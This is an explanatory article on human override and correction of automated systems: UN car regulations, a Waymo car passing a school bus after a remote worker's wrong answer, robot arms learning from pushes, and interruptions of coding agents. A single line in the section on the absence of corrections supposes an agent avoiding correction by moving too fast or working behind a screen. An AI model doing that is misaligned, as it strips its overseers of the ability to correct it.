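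A separate clause covers emergency manoeuvres, in which the car brakes hard or swerves to avoid an imminent collision. The car may delay switching off automated driving until the risk has gone, even if the driver did nothing to cause it. This delay could prevent some of the collisions in *Who's the Boss?*, where drivers resisted correct swerves.

### When the car's detection is wrong

The objection to both clauses is that the car tests the driver's input against its own perception of the road, which may be wrong. But a missed obstacle alone is not enough to make the car suppress the input. If the software overlooks a mattress in the lane and the driver steers into a clear lane beside it, the car detects no collision risk and has to yield once the input passes the threshold.

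Suppressing the driver's steering becomes dangerous when the software detects something in the driver's escape path. The software may mistake a radar reflection for a vehicle in the empty lane and block the swerve, so the car hits the mattress the driver was trying to avoid. A correct detection can also cause harm. Suppose the software detects a row of plastic cones but not the person lying in the road beside them. Steering into the cones is the right choice, but the definition of imminent risk covers any obstacle and does not treat hitting a person as worse than hitting a cone. The software would predict only the collision with the cones and could lawfully block the steering that would cause it.

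When a car wrongly suppresses a driver's input, the driver is in much the same position as the disconnected drivers in the experiment by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, none of whom could counter a false swerve.

Regulation 157 partly addresses perception errors. A single perception malfunction "should not induce hazardous event", and the manufacturer has to show how its design achieves this. The "should" is weaker than the "shall" used in most of the regulation. A second type of sensor could reveal that the radar has detected a vehicle that does not exist, but both sensors can also miss the same person.

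The car must also record every reduction or suppression of driver input, so investigators can find out how often it happens, but they would need other evidence to learn whether the obstacle was real. The regulation does not require the car to signal suppression to the driver, who might reasonably conclude that the steering has failed when it has no effect.

The exception is defensible at Level 3 because Level 3 systems are designed for drivers who may not be paying attention. But as with false swerves, its value depends on how often the car is wrong, and the clause sets no limit on how often the car may wrongly suppress the driver's input.

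### Amendments in 2026

Recent changes to Regulation 171 let the car do more before the driver intervenes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a new series of amendments went to the June 2026 session of the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that adopts these rules. It covers manoeuvres that the system starts itself, either off the highway or when the car is not prompting the driver to hold the wheel. Another proposal would allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads.

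The summaries of these amendments mention no change to the 50 N limit or to the driver's priority. But a driver with no hands on the wheel would have to reach for it before overriding the system, and might be countering a lane change they did not request. Under the original text, the system should already give three seconds' notice of such a manoeuvre where possible, but a driver as slow as van Dintel's drivers would take about two of those seconds to react.

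As the car takes over more of the driving, people pay less attention, yet the driver stays legally responsible for everything the car does. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objects to this combination in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*. The criticism is fair because the reasoning for giving the driver priority depends on the driver having watched the road.

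For Regulation 157, a May 2026 proposal concerns software identification and updates, and its summary mentions no change to the override clauses.

### Draft Regulation 185

The World Forum has also approved a regulation for automated driving more generally, including driverless vehicles. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, reports that a companion global technical regulation was adopted on June 24, 2026. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected the framework to enter into force in about a month.

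In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement six months to object to draft Regulation 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, which would be around the end of January 2027. In early December 2026, it is still legally a draft. The companion regulation belongs to a different agreement. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that each country has to decide whether and how to implement it.

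Draft Regulation 185 distinguishes automated features that rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over when asked, from features that do not. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes this distinction and notes that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving the conditions they were designed for.

The system hands control to the user through a "deactivation procedure", which either of them can start. Summaries of change requests on GlobalAutoRegs show that the draft makes the handover depend on whether the user is "suitably engaged", a test that includes touching the steering wheel and looking at an area relevant to driving. According to the same summaries, the draft does not clearly define when a procedure started by the system begins, and it could be read as requiring the car to start one whenever a user asks.

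That reading would be dangerous in a car that needs no fallback user, because the person asking might be drunk or unlicensed. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that such a car start the procedure only if it can assess the user as available to drive. The car would have to respond to every request to deactivate, but it could refuse the request. GlobalAutoRegs also summarizes these proposals.

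The same group proposed a gradual handover. The car would reduce its control as the user took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. If the user was not suitably engaged in time, the car would end the handover and stop. If the user had started the handover, the car could instead continue driving itself as before. In either case, the car would have to tell the user promptly that the handover had ended and why, which is more than Regulation 157 requires when a car suppresses a driver's steering.

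Under these proposals, the car would assess the person's fitness to drive and the quality of their driving during the handover. A mistaken assessment could keep a capable driver from taking over a faulty car. A car that refuses to hand over the steering could still stop when asked, and a passenger who is unfit to drive may have good reason to want it to pull over.

The draft now before the treaty countries does not include the proposals. A new working group, due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on December 7, 2026, has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

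## A Waymo car, a stopped school bus and a remote worker's wrong answer

A Waymo taxi has no driver to override its steering, but remote workers can influence where it goes by answering questions from its software. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, received a wrong answer from one of these workers and then drove past a school bus while children were boarding.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. It flashed its red lights and extended both stop arms. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the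 first vehicle to stop.

Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The vehicle behind it also passed the bus. There was no crash.

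### What the car asks and what the worker sees

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere sends to a driverless vehicle without steering it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a system in which the car asks a remote worker questions. For example, if the cones at a construction site are in an unusual pattern, the car may ask which lane they close. The worker sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the feeds. The worker can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

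Workers do not watch the cars between requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, the software may send a request even when it could confidently proceed alone. Workers answer in seconds, but the software resolves most requests itself before a worker answers. Waymo measures workers on correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time could discourage workers from rewinding the video, although Waymo also suspends their certification for mistakes until they have retrained.

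Waymo does not rely on these workers to prevent collisions. After one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a worker in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

Waymo says in its letter that the car decides whether to follow advice and is designed to reject unsafe suggested paths. In one of the company's videos, a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's driverless trucks also act on a suggestion only when they can do so safely. Tesla gives its remote workers more control, letting them briefly drive a robotaxi directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

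A driver who pulls the wheel past the override threshold to avoid a pothole changes the car's path, even if the driver is mistaken about the pothole. The worker in Michigan only answered a question, and the software kept control of the steering, brakes and motor. Waymo's software can reject any answer, whereas United Nations rules let a Level 3 car suppress a driver's input only when that input would cause an imminent collision.

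Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that supplying one additional input is enough to make someone a driver, and that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help. Level 2 is a poor description, because the worker in Michigan had not been watching the road and could not brake. But Koopman is right that a person can determine what the car does without a pedal or a wheel, in this case by answering its question.

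### Why the car did not reject the answer

Senator Edward J. Markey's office concludes in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that the Austin incident casts doubt on the industry's assurance that its cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, at least when the advice is a factual answer. Software can check a suggested path against sensor data and refuse it if a cyclist is in the way, but the answer "No" gave the car no path to check. The lane past the bus was presumably clear, so a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong. The best evidence against the answer was the car's own detection of the lights and stop arms, and that detection was what the question was about.

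Markey's office also asks whether the worker lacked a US driver's license or saw outdated video. Neither seems likely to explain the wrong answer. The Waymo workers without US licenses are overseas, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centers, which matters little when a bus is stopped with its stop arms out.

The passing traffic may have misled the worker. Four vehicles had driven past the bus before the worker answered, and someone glancing at the video might have inferred that the signals were off. The NTSB does not address this possibility and has not explained the mistake.

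### What a "No" should do to the car's estimate

Software can treat a person's answer as an instruction or as evidence that may be wrong. If it treats the answer as evidence, it must combine it with what the sensors have already detected. The standard method is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Some robots also treat a person's push as evidence and use it to infer a goal.

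Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software assigns a 90 percent probability to the signals being active. Suppose also that workers answer correctly 95 percent of the time, whether the signals are on or off. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

P(active | "No") = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

In 1,000 such encounters, the signals would be active in 900, and workers would wrongly answer "No" in 45 of those. In the other 100, they would correctly answer "No" 95 times. So 45 of the 140 "No" answers, or about one in three, would be wrong, even though each worker is right 19 times out of 20. The share is this high because the signals are active in most of the encounters.

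The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Car's estimate before asking | After "No" from a worker who is right 95% of the time | After "No" from a worker who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 70% | 11% | 37% |
| 90% | 32% | 69% |
| 99% | 84% | 96% |

The last column matters because cars send the ambiguous cases to workers. A worker who is right 95 percent of the time may do worse when the bus is half hidden or lit from behind by a low sun. The worker also sees the bus through the car's cameras, so anything that hides the bus's lights from the software may hide them from the worker too.

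The NTSB's preliminary report does not give the car's actual confidence or its decision rule. The software may have started with an estimate much lower than 90 percent, or it may have treated the worker's answer as final. Waymo's cars sometimes send questions to remote workers even when they could confidently proceed, so the question reveals little about how confident this car was.

### How sure the car should be before driving on

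A probability does not by itself determine whether the car should go. That also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the signals are active, H the average harm of passing a bus whose signals are active, and W the cost of waiting for one whose signals are off. Driving on has the lower expected cost only if

p × H < (1 − p) × W

which is the same as

p < W / (W + H)

Most illegal passes hurt nobody, and H averages over those too. But a needless wait usually just delays the car by about a minute and irritates the drivers behind it, whereas a pass can put the car in the path of a child. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one Austin incident, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

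If passing is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should drive on only when p is below about 1 percent. If p is 32 percent, driving on would make sense only if passing were no more than about twice as bad as waiting needlessly, which is hard to defend.

With the 1 percent threshold, a single "No" from a worker who is right 95 percent of the time justifies driving on only if the car's own estimate was already below 16 percent. If the estimate was 90 percent, a single "No" would be enough only from a worker who is wrong no more than about once in 900 answers. If workers' mistakes are independent, two "No" answers would lower the probability from 90 percent to 2.4 percent, and three would lower it to 0.13 percent. But a second worker looking at the same footage might easily repeat the first one's mistake.

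The car can also wait and look again. A bus that is loading children will eventually retract its stop arms and leave, which settles the question more reliably than another opinion would. But a car that misreads a parked bus might block the lane for a long time, and remote assistance exists partly to help cars out of such situations. A reasonable compromise would be to let one worker's answer keep the car stopped but require stronger evidence before it moves.

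### A recall with a different cause

The Austin incident was one of many, and a remote worker's answer does not explain them all. The federal investigation began with an incident in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came from a side street and stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and along its other side past the extended stop arm. The account does not mention remote assistance.

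In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over a software fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 20 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way, or in the way of another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to this behavior.

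Waymo updated its whole fleet between November 5 and 17, before it filed the recall. In the new software, staying stopped for a bus with active signals takes priority over getting out of the way. This rule would not help a car whose software had accepted a worker's "No", because the software would no longer classify the signals as active. The January incident could therefore have happened even if the remedy worked as Waymo intended.

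Other incidents followed the update. According to The Robot Report, Austin's school district documented 19 violations in the fall of 2025, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating when children were traveling to and from school, as the district had requested. Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

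Two days after the January 12 incident, a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another case on March 25. It is not publicly known whether remote workers contributed to either one. Markey had asked Waymo for details of any crash or near miss involving remote assistance, but the company declined in its letter, citing confidentiality. All seven companies Markey questioned also refused to disclose how often their remote workers intervene.

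Human drivers pass school buses illegally too, as the drivers of the other five vehicles did on East Oltorf Street. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that Waymo's record on this kind of violation is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', which Koopman calls a back-of-the-envelope figure. Comparisons are difficult because the count depends on how violations are detected. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while the Atlanta reports depended on witnesses.

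### The investigations as of December 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal. If remote workers' answers caused some of these later incidents, better software for recognizing priority vehicles would not be enough.

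Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA closed its original investigation in favor of the query and is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations around school buses since March. The query could lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

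Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November over two other faults (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. As in the school bus problem, the cars with the second fault stopped correctly and then moved too soon, but nothing so far connects the second fault to remote assistance.

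The NTSB was still investigating the school bus incidents in November. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB's recommendations will not be binding, but its investigation may show how the car used the worker's answer and why the worker gave it.

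## Robot arms that learn from being pushed

A robot arm is carrying a coffee mug from a cupboard to a table. It holds the mug so high that a slip would break it, so a person sitting nearby pushes the arm down. Most arms designed to work near people give way to such a push and then return to their planned path. They use impedance control, which simulates a spring and a damper that pull the arm toward the path, much as a lane-centering motor turns the steering wheel back when the driver lets go. The method protects the person but doesn't change the plan, so they have to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table.

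Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that a robot arm wastes information if it only yields to a push like a spring. People usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about what they want. The researchers' arm still yields, but it also changes its plan for the rest of the task.

### From a push to a new plan

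The arm chooses the path with the lowest cost. Its designers list the features of a path that might matter, such as the mug's height above the table or the length of the path, and the software gives each feature a weight:

cost = θ₁·Φ₁ + θ₂·Φ₂ + …

Each Φ is a feature summed along the whole path, and each θ is the weight of that feature. The person knows the right weights, while the robot starts with estimates. When someone pushes the arm, the software takes four steps.

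1. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push. The bend spreads to neighboring points so that the path stays smooth, and the start and end stay where they were.
2. It adds up the features along the bent path and along the planned one.
3. It updates the weights: θ' = θ − α[Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)], where α sets the size of the change.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights, and the simulated spring now pulls toward that path.

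The 2017 paper has a plus sign in the third step because its weights measure reward. The minus sign is for weights that measure cost, as in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020).

Suppose the push lowers the height feature from 12 to 8, and α is 0.1. The weight on height changes by −0.1 × (8 − 12) = 0.4, so a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.6. The next table shows how this affects the choice between two invented paths, with the weight on length fixed at 1.

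| Path | Height feature | Length feature | Cost before the push | Cost after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 10 | 12.4 | 17.2 |
| Low | 8 | 11 | 12.6 | 15.8 |

Before the push, the high path scores slightly better than the low one. The push reverses this, so the arm keeps the mug low when the person lets go. The new weight also applies where the person never pushed the arm, so an arm pushed toward one table will also stay closer to a second table further along.

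*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared, in simulation, an arm using this method with one that only bent its path, without changing its weights. The learning arm was avoiding a laptop by itself after four corrections, while the other needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

They also explain why the arm replans from the original starting point rather than from wherever the person has pushed it. If the new path always began at the arm's current position, the spring would never be stretched and the person would feel no resistance. Without that resistance, the person could not easily feel where the arm was planning to go or whether it needed another push. The resistance provides the direct feedback that Abbink and colleagues want from shared control.

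### People as noisy choosers

Nobody pushes a robot arm perfectly, so the method needs a model of how people's corrections relate to what they want. It assumes that people choose better corrections more often, but not always. Researchers call this model "noisily rational", and in terms of cost it is

P(correction) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The cost here is the one the person has in mind, including the effort of pushing. The number β sets how reliably people choose the lower-cost correction. Suppose one correction has a cost of 2 and another has a cost of 3. People choose between them at random if β is 0, but they choose the first 73 percent of the time if β is 1 and 95 percent of the time if β is 3.

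The update rule follows from this model. Write ΔΦ for the change in features, Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned). With β set to 1 and a standard approximation, the logarithm of the correction's probability is −θ·ΔΦ plus terms that do not involve the weights. The robot also assumes that the right weights are probably close to its current estimate, θ̂, which adds −‖θ − θ̂‖²/(2α). The best new estimate maximizes the sum, so its derivative must be zero:

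−ΔΦ − (θ − θ̂)/α = 0

Solving for θ gives the update rule, θ̂ − αΔΦ. So α measures how uncertain the robot is about its current weights. The more uncertain it is, the more it should change its plan after one push.

The rule keeps a single best guess of the weights because computing a probability for every possible set would take too long during a push. In a simple simulation by Losey and colleagues, this method did only slightly worse than one that tracked probabilities. When the simulated person followed the noisy model, the arm's regret (how much worse it did than an arm that knew the right weights) was 0.62 with the single guess and 0.55 with probabilities.

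### The first user study

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup and made one of three mistakes: tilting the cup, carrying it too high, or passing over a laptop. Each participant saw the path the arm was supposed to take, then tried to make the arm follow it with as little pushing as possible. They did each task twice with the learning arm and twice with an arm that used only impedance control.

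With the learning arm, people pushed with less total force and for less time, and the arm's path was closer to the right one. All three differences were significant (p < 0.0001). Participants also rated both arms on seven-point scales, where higher is better.

| Rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
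| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The learning arm was no easier to predict. One participant said that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" and then did the task correctly. The two invented paths above suggest how this could happen. The plan switches to the low path all at once when the weight on height passes 0.25. Before that, a push changes the weight but not the plan. A real arm has many paths to choose from, so its changes would usually be smaller, but an obstacle such as a laptop can still force a choice between two very different routes.

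The study was also an easy test. In each task the robot had only one wrong weight, and its designers had already given it the right feature. It is unsurprising that an arm that could learn this weight beat one that could learn nothing.

### When a push changes too much

It is hard to push a seven-jointed arm downward without also turning its hand. Suppose the push that lowers the height feature from 12 to 8 also tilts the cup, raising a tilt feature from 1 to 3. The update rule treats both changes as intended. It raises the weight on height by 0.4 and lowers the weight on tilt by 0.2, so the arm now does less to avoid spilling the coffee. The person then has to make a second correction to undo part of the first.

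Losey and colleagues therefore tried a version that learns one feature at a time. It puts all the features on a common scale, then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, height changed by 4 and tilt by 2, so the tilt weight stays the same. In simulations with a clumsy person, the arm needed correcting at an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated one at a time.

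The results with twelve human participants were more mixed. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, learning one feature at a time gave better final weights. When only the height was wrong, this method preserved the cup's angle better but learned the height less well, possibly because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the rule would have updated the tilt weight and discarded the information about height. Participants thought this version was better at learning what they meant and needed less undoing, but they spent about as much time and force on both versions.

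### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

Learning one feature at a time does not help if the right feature is missing. Suppose the robot represents the cup's height but not its angle, and the person twists the arm to level the cup. The twist also moves the cup up or down a little. The robot can interpret the push only as a preference about height, so it changes the weight it gives to height. Bobu and colleagues show an arm in this situation learning the wrong weights and swinging up and down as the person keeps correcting it.

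Keeping track of uncertainty about the weights does not solve this, because every set of weights the robot considers lacks the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues have the robot ask how well any of them could explain the push. Their software calculates the smallest push that would have caused the same change in the features it knows, and compares it with the actual push:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

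Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient one, and k and λ are constants. A person who wants the cup lower will push roughly straight down, so u is close to u* and β̂ is high. A person who is leveling the cup uses a lot of force that doesn't efficiently change its height, so β̂ is low. If the smallest sufficient push is 3 units, an actual push of 3.2 gives a β̂ about 13 times as high as an actual push of 5.

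The software turns β̂ into a probability p that the push concerns a feature it knows, using pushes recorded from people whose aims the researchers had chosen. In outline, the update becomes

θ' = θ − α·p·[Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)]

In the height example, the weight rises by 0.36 if p is 0.9 but by only 0.04 if p is 0.1. A push therefore gives some evidence of how much to trust the robot's interpretation of it, unlike a one-word answer such as the Waymo worker's "No".

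Twelve people tried this method and the ordinary update in four tasks. The new method kept the arm significantly closer to the right path in the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), but made no difference in the two where it had the feature. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but did not rate the robot as better at understanding them or completing the task. This is to be expected, since the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing and cannot supply the missing feature.

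The robot can also make both of the errors that a steering override can make. If someone pushes awkwardly to correct a feature the robot knows, the push looks unexplained and the robot largely ignores it. The robot can also mistake a correction about an unknown feature for one about a known feature, if the known feature happens to explain the push. Bobu and colleagues found this second error when people guided an arm through whole movements to show it how to keep a cup away from their bodies. Some of these paths also avoided a laptop, which the robot knew about, and from one such path the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered.

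Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask about a push it cannot explain, while one helping a person nearby might dismiss the push and carry on. Dismissing it is riskier, because a push that fits none of the robot's features may mean that its objective leaves out something important. A person pushing an arm away from their face should not have to push in a direction the software rates as efficient. If the robot dismisses the push, the simulated spring still lets the person move the arm, but the arm will come back.

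### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

The confusion between the laptop and the person's body arises because moving the arm changes its distance from everything at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes letting the person move the objects instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion stays the same, only the object that moved can explain why it became acceptable.

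They tested this on a scene with a laptop that the arm should avoid and a cup beside it that it could ignore. When trained on corrections to the arm, all of their models learned to avoid the area around both objects instead of just the laptop. When trained on edits that moved the laptop away, a model that used each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned something close to the right answer. Two models that inferred the relations between objects learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method could not connect the preference with the laptop.

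The researchers made all the edits themselves, so the experiment does not show that other people's edits would be as useful. Editing a scene also takes longer than pushing an arm, so it can't help when coffee is about to spill. Editing seems better suited to teaching a robot before it starts work.

### Corrections that only make sense together

Some corrections are misleading on their own, even if the robot knows every relevant feature and the person pushes well. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that holds a grocery bag between two arms and is heading for a wet patch on the table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from the wet patch brings it closer to the second and squeezes the bag. The person then moves the second arm to make room again.

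The ordinary update treats each push as independent, so after the first one the robot wrongly learns that the person wants the bag squeezed. Learning only from the final path avoids this mistake, but the robot learns nothing until the task is over. The final path may also include stretches where the robot squeezed the bag, because the person could not fix everything at once.

Li and colleagues score the whole series of pushes so far. For each candidate set of weights, the software adds up how good the path was after each push, counting recent pushes more heavily, and subtracts the person's effort. It then compares this score with the best score possible with the same number of pushes if those weights were right. The software does the slow part of the calculation, finding the best possible series, before the task begins. In experiments online and with real robots, this method outperformed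 both learning from each push separately and learning from the final path.

### What the timing of a correction adds

All these methods use where and how a person pushes. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, asked whether the timing of an intervention is useful too. Their data came from 120 people who each watched a robot arm try to put 64 blocks into matching holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. It followed fixed paths and everyone received the full bonus, but participants believed that the robot was learning and that their bonus depended on its success.

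The researchers trained a model to predict when people would step in, based on seven features of the robot's motion. It did better than a model that used only path efficiency, which is how the noisily rational model is usually applied to interventions. People seem to react to several things, including whether the arm is moving in the direction they expect. The noisily rational model may be good enough for interpreting a push without fully explaining why the person decided to push.

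Timing also helped the software guess which hole the person had in mind. For corrections in the first 90 percent of the movement, the software guessed better when it combined timing with where the person took hold of the arm and which way they first moved it than when it used timing alone or the other two cues alone. When the researchers included later corrections, adding timing made the guesses worse. By then the arm was usually close to the right hole, and the software could infer the goal well enough from the person's grip. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because people generally released the arm very near the goal.

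Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 of these corrections, all from the first 90 percent of the movement, to learn how good each moment of a path seemed to the person. They trained on sets of comparisons. In one set, they assumed that the corrected path was better at each moment than the path it replaced. In another, they assumed that the robot's behavior got steadily worse until the person stepped in, and in a third, that it improved for a while and then got worse. The table shows results from the runs they used to choose between designs. The goal error is how far the software's guesses about the goal were from the truth, and lower is better in both columns.

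| Assumption behind the comparisons | Goal error | Error in predicting when the person would step in |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path beats the one it replaced | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Behavior got steadily worse | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Behavior improved, then got worse | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

People's actions after stepping in therefore predicted their goal better than the robot's actions beforehand did, but the robot's actions better predicted when people would step in. A model that combined the first two assumptions predicted both well, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data, but it was not significantly better at either task than the best single assumption.

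The timing prediction is of limited use because every path in the data ended in a correction. The model estimated how long a person would wait before stepping in, assuming they would, but a working robot would first have to predict whether they would step in at all. No robot has yet acted on the learned values, so it is unknown whether using them would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

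### What it means when nobody pushes

Under the 2017 update rule, a robot that nobody pushes learns nothing, because the corrected path and the planned path are the same. This seems to waste information, since if a person watches the arm carry a mug across the room and does nothing, the path is probably acceptable. Wang and Fitzgerald cite work by Spencer and colleagues that uses both interventions and their absence to limit what the robot can infer about its own behavior.

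How much a robot can learn from not being pushed depends on whether the person would have pushed it if something had been wrong. Suppose the robot estimates a 30 percent chance, an invented figure, that its path is wrong, and then nobody pushes.

| Person nearby | Chance of no push if the path is right | Chance of no push if the path is wrong | Chance that the path is wrong, after no push |
|---|---|---|---|
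| Watching, with the arm in reach | 98% | 20% | 8% |
| Looking at a phone | 98% | 95% | 29% |

The lack of a push is good evidence that the robot's path is right if the person is paying attention, but almost no evidence if the person is distracted. A robot that cannot distinguish the two cases may treat inattention as approval. The error grows if the software counts every moment as separate evidence. If it checked ten times a second during a 15-second movement, it would record 150 moments without a push. If it applied the second row of the table to each one, it would estimate the probability that its path was wrong at less than half a percent, even though the person had never looked up.

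Even an attentive person may notice a fault and not correct it. In the model behind the update rule, people push only if the improvement is worth the effort. If a lower path would be better by 3 units but pushing the arm would take 4 units of effort, the person leaves it alone. The robot can then conclude that its path is tolerable, but not that it is what the person wants. Similarly, some of Gómez Mena's drivers followed the steering guidance they were given, but this does not show that it was what they wanted.

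A robot also should not infer too much from a lack of corrections halfway through a task. Participants in the block experiment often waited until the end to step in, so the lack of a correction at the midpoint did little to predict whether one was coming. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Wang and colleagues report that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. People may therefore wait longer to correct a robot that seems clumsy, and the robot should not treat that delay as a sign that it is doing well.

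The person must also be able to push the arm. An arm that moves too fast to catch, or works behind a screen, will receive few corrections even if it performs badly. An agent with a reason to avoid correction could create these conditions itself.

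## People interrupting software agents

A developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, to add a phone-number field to a sign-up form. Ten minutes later, the agent has added the field, changed the customer database to store it, and started rewriting the code that checks all the form's other fields. The developer notices the rewrite and presses the interrupt key.

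That keypress can carry any of four messages.

| Message | What should happen to the work so far | What the agent should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | It stays as it is | Nothing, until the developer writes again |
| Undo | The agent reverses it | Wait |
| Do it differently | The agent keeps whatever fits the new instruction | Continue under the new instruction |
| Let me do this part | It stays as it is | Leave that part alone, then work from the result |

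An agent that interprets "stop" as "do it differently" will start on another approach nobody asked for. If it interprets "let me do this part" as "undo", it may delete code the developer was about to build on. Even a clear "undo" can be ambiguous. If the agent has added a phone-number field and rewritten existing code, the developer may want to reverse both changes or only the rewrite.

A keypress that interrupts a software agent doesn't indicate what the agent should do instead, whereas a pull on a steering wheel indicates a direction. But the agent can usually stop and wait for an explanation, which a car at 130 km/h cannot do. Most work with software agents is traded control, in which the agent and the person take turns. It becomes shared control when a developer edits a file that the agent is still working on.

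### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest set of figures, which covers Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. A turn is one prompt and everything the agent does before it next stops. Users with about ten sessions behind them interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking permission in over 40 percent of sessions by their 750th, compared with roughly 20 percent for newer users.

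Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. And people who never learned to supervise the agent may have stopped using it long before 750 sessions.

Interruptions are rare relative to the number of actions an agent takes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that agents take around ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. At that average, a user who interrupts 9 percent of turns interrupts about once every 110 actions.

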